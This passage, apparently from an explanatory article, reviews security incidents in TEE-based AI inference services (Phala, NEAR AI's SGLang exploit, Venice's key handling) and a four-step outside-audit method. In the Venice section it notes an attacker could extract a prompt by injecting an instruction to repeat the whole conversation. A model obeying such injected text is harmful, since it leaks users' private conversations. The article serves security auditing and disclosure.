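In June, Phala had another incident that began outside the TEE. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes how an attacker used a bug in the company's cloud management interface to change other customers' confidential virtual machines. Phala fixed the bug, reversed the changes and banned the accounts. A client that checks measurements should reject a machine whose measured software or settings have changed, but a client that doesn't check would keep using it.

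### What outside auditors can check

Anyone can audit a TEE service if its operator publishes enough material. The method that Miller describes comes to four steps:

1. Build the public source code and compare the result with the published hash.
2. Request a quote from the running machine and check that it contains the same measurement.
3. Use public logs to find out which versions ran on earlier dates.
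4. Look for anything the host can change, or connect to, without changing the measurement.

The first three steps are mostly comparisons that a program can make. The fourth requires somebody to understand the whole system, including software that nobody attests. Volunteers do most of this work. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack, and of no provider whose bug bounty covers that software.

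An audit can come close to finding an attack and still miss it, as happened with NEAR AI, another provider that uses TEEs. Its servers run SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. SGLang has an administrative function that loads new weights and can also execute incoming data as code. NEAR AI never set the administrator's password that is supposed to protect this function. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy, to reach an administrative function from outside and run malicious code inside the TEE.

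teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every software image NEAR AI had released since July. It noted the missing password in August and added in September that only the proxy stood between the administrative functions and the internet. But it missed the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. All of this was in software that the measurement covered, so the quote was accurate even though the program it identified was vulnerable.

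Venice, a service that resells TEE-based inference, had a weakness in how it handled encryption keys. Venice encrypts prompts so that only the TEE can read them, and the TEE encrypts its answer with a key sent alongside the prompt. That key travels in an unencrypted part of the message, which Venice's server rewrites on every request. The security researcher KTibow pointed out that an insider, or anyone who broke into that server, could substitute their own key and read the answer. They could also obtain the prompt by adding an instruction to repeat the whole conversation.

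Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the problem. Attestation could not reveal it, because the approved program was running its code as written. The client could prevent both forms of the attack by encrypting the entire conversation and the key for the answer as one authenticated message, so that the gateway couldn't add to the text or replace the key.
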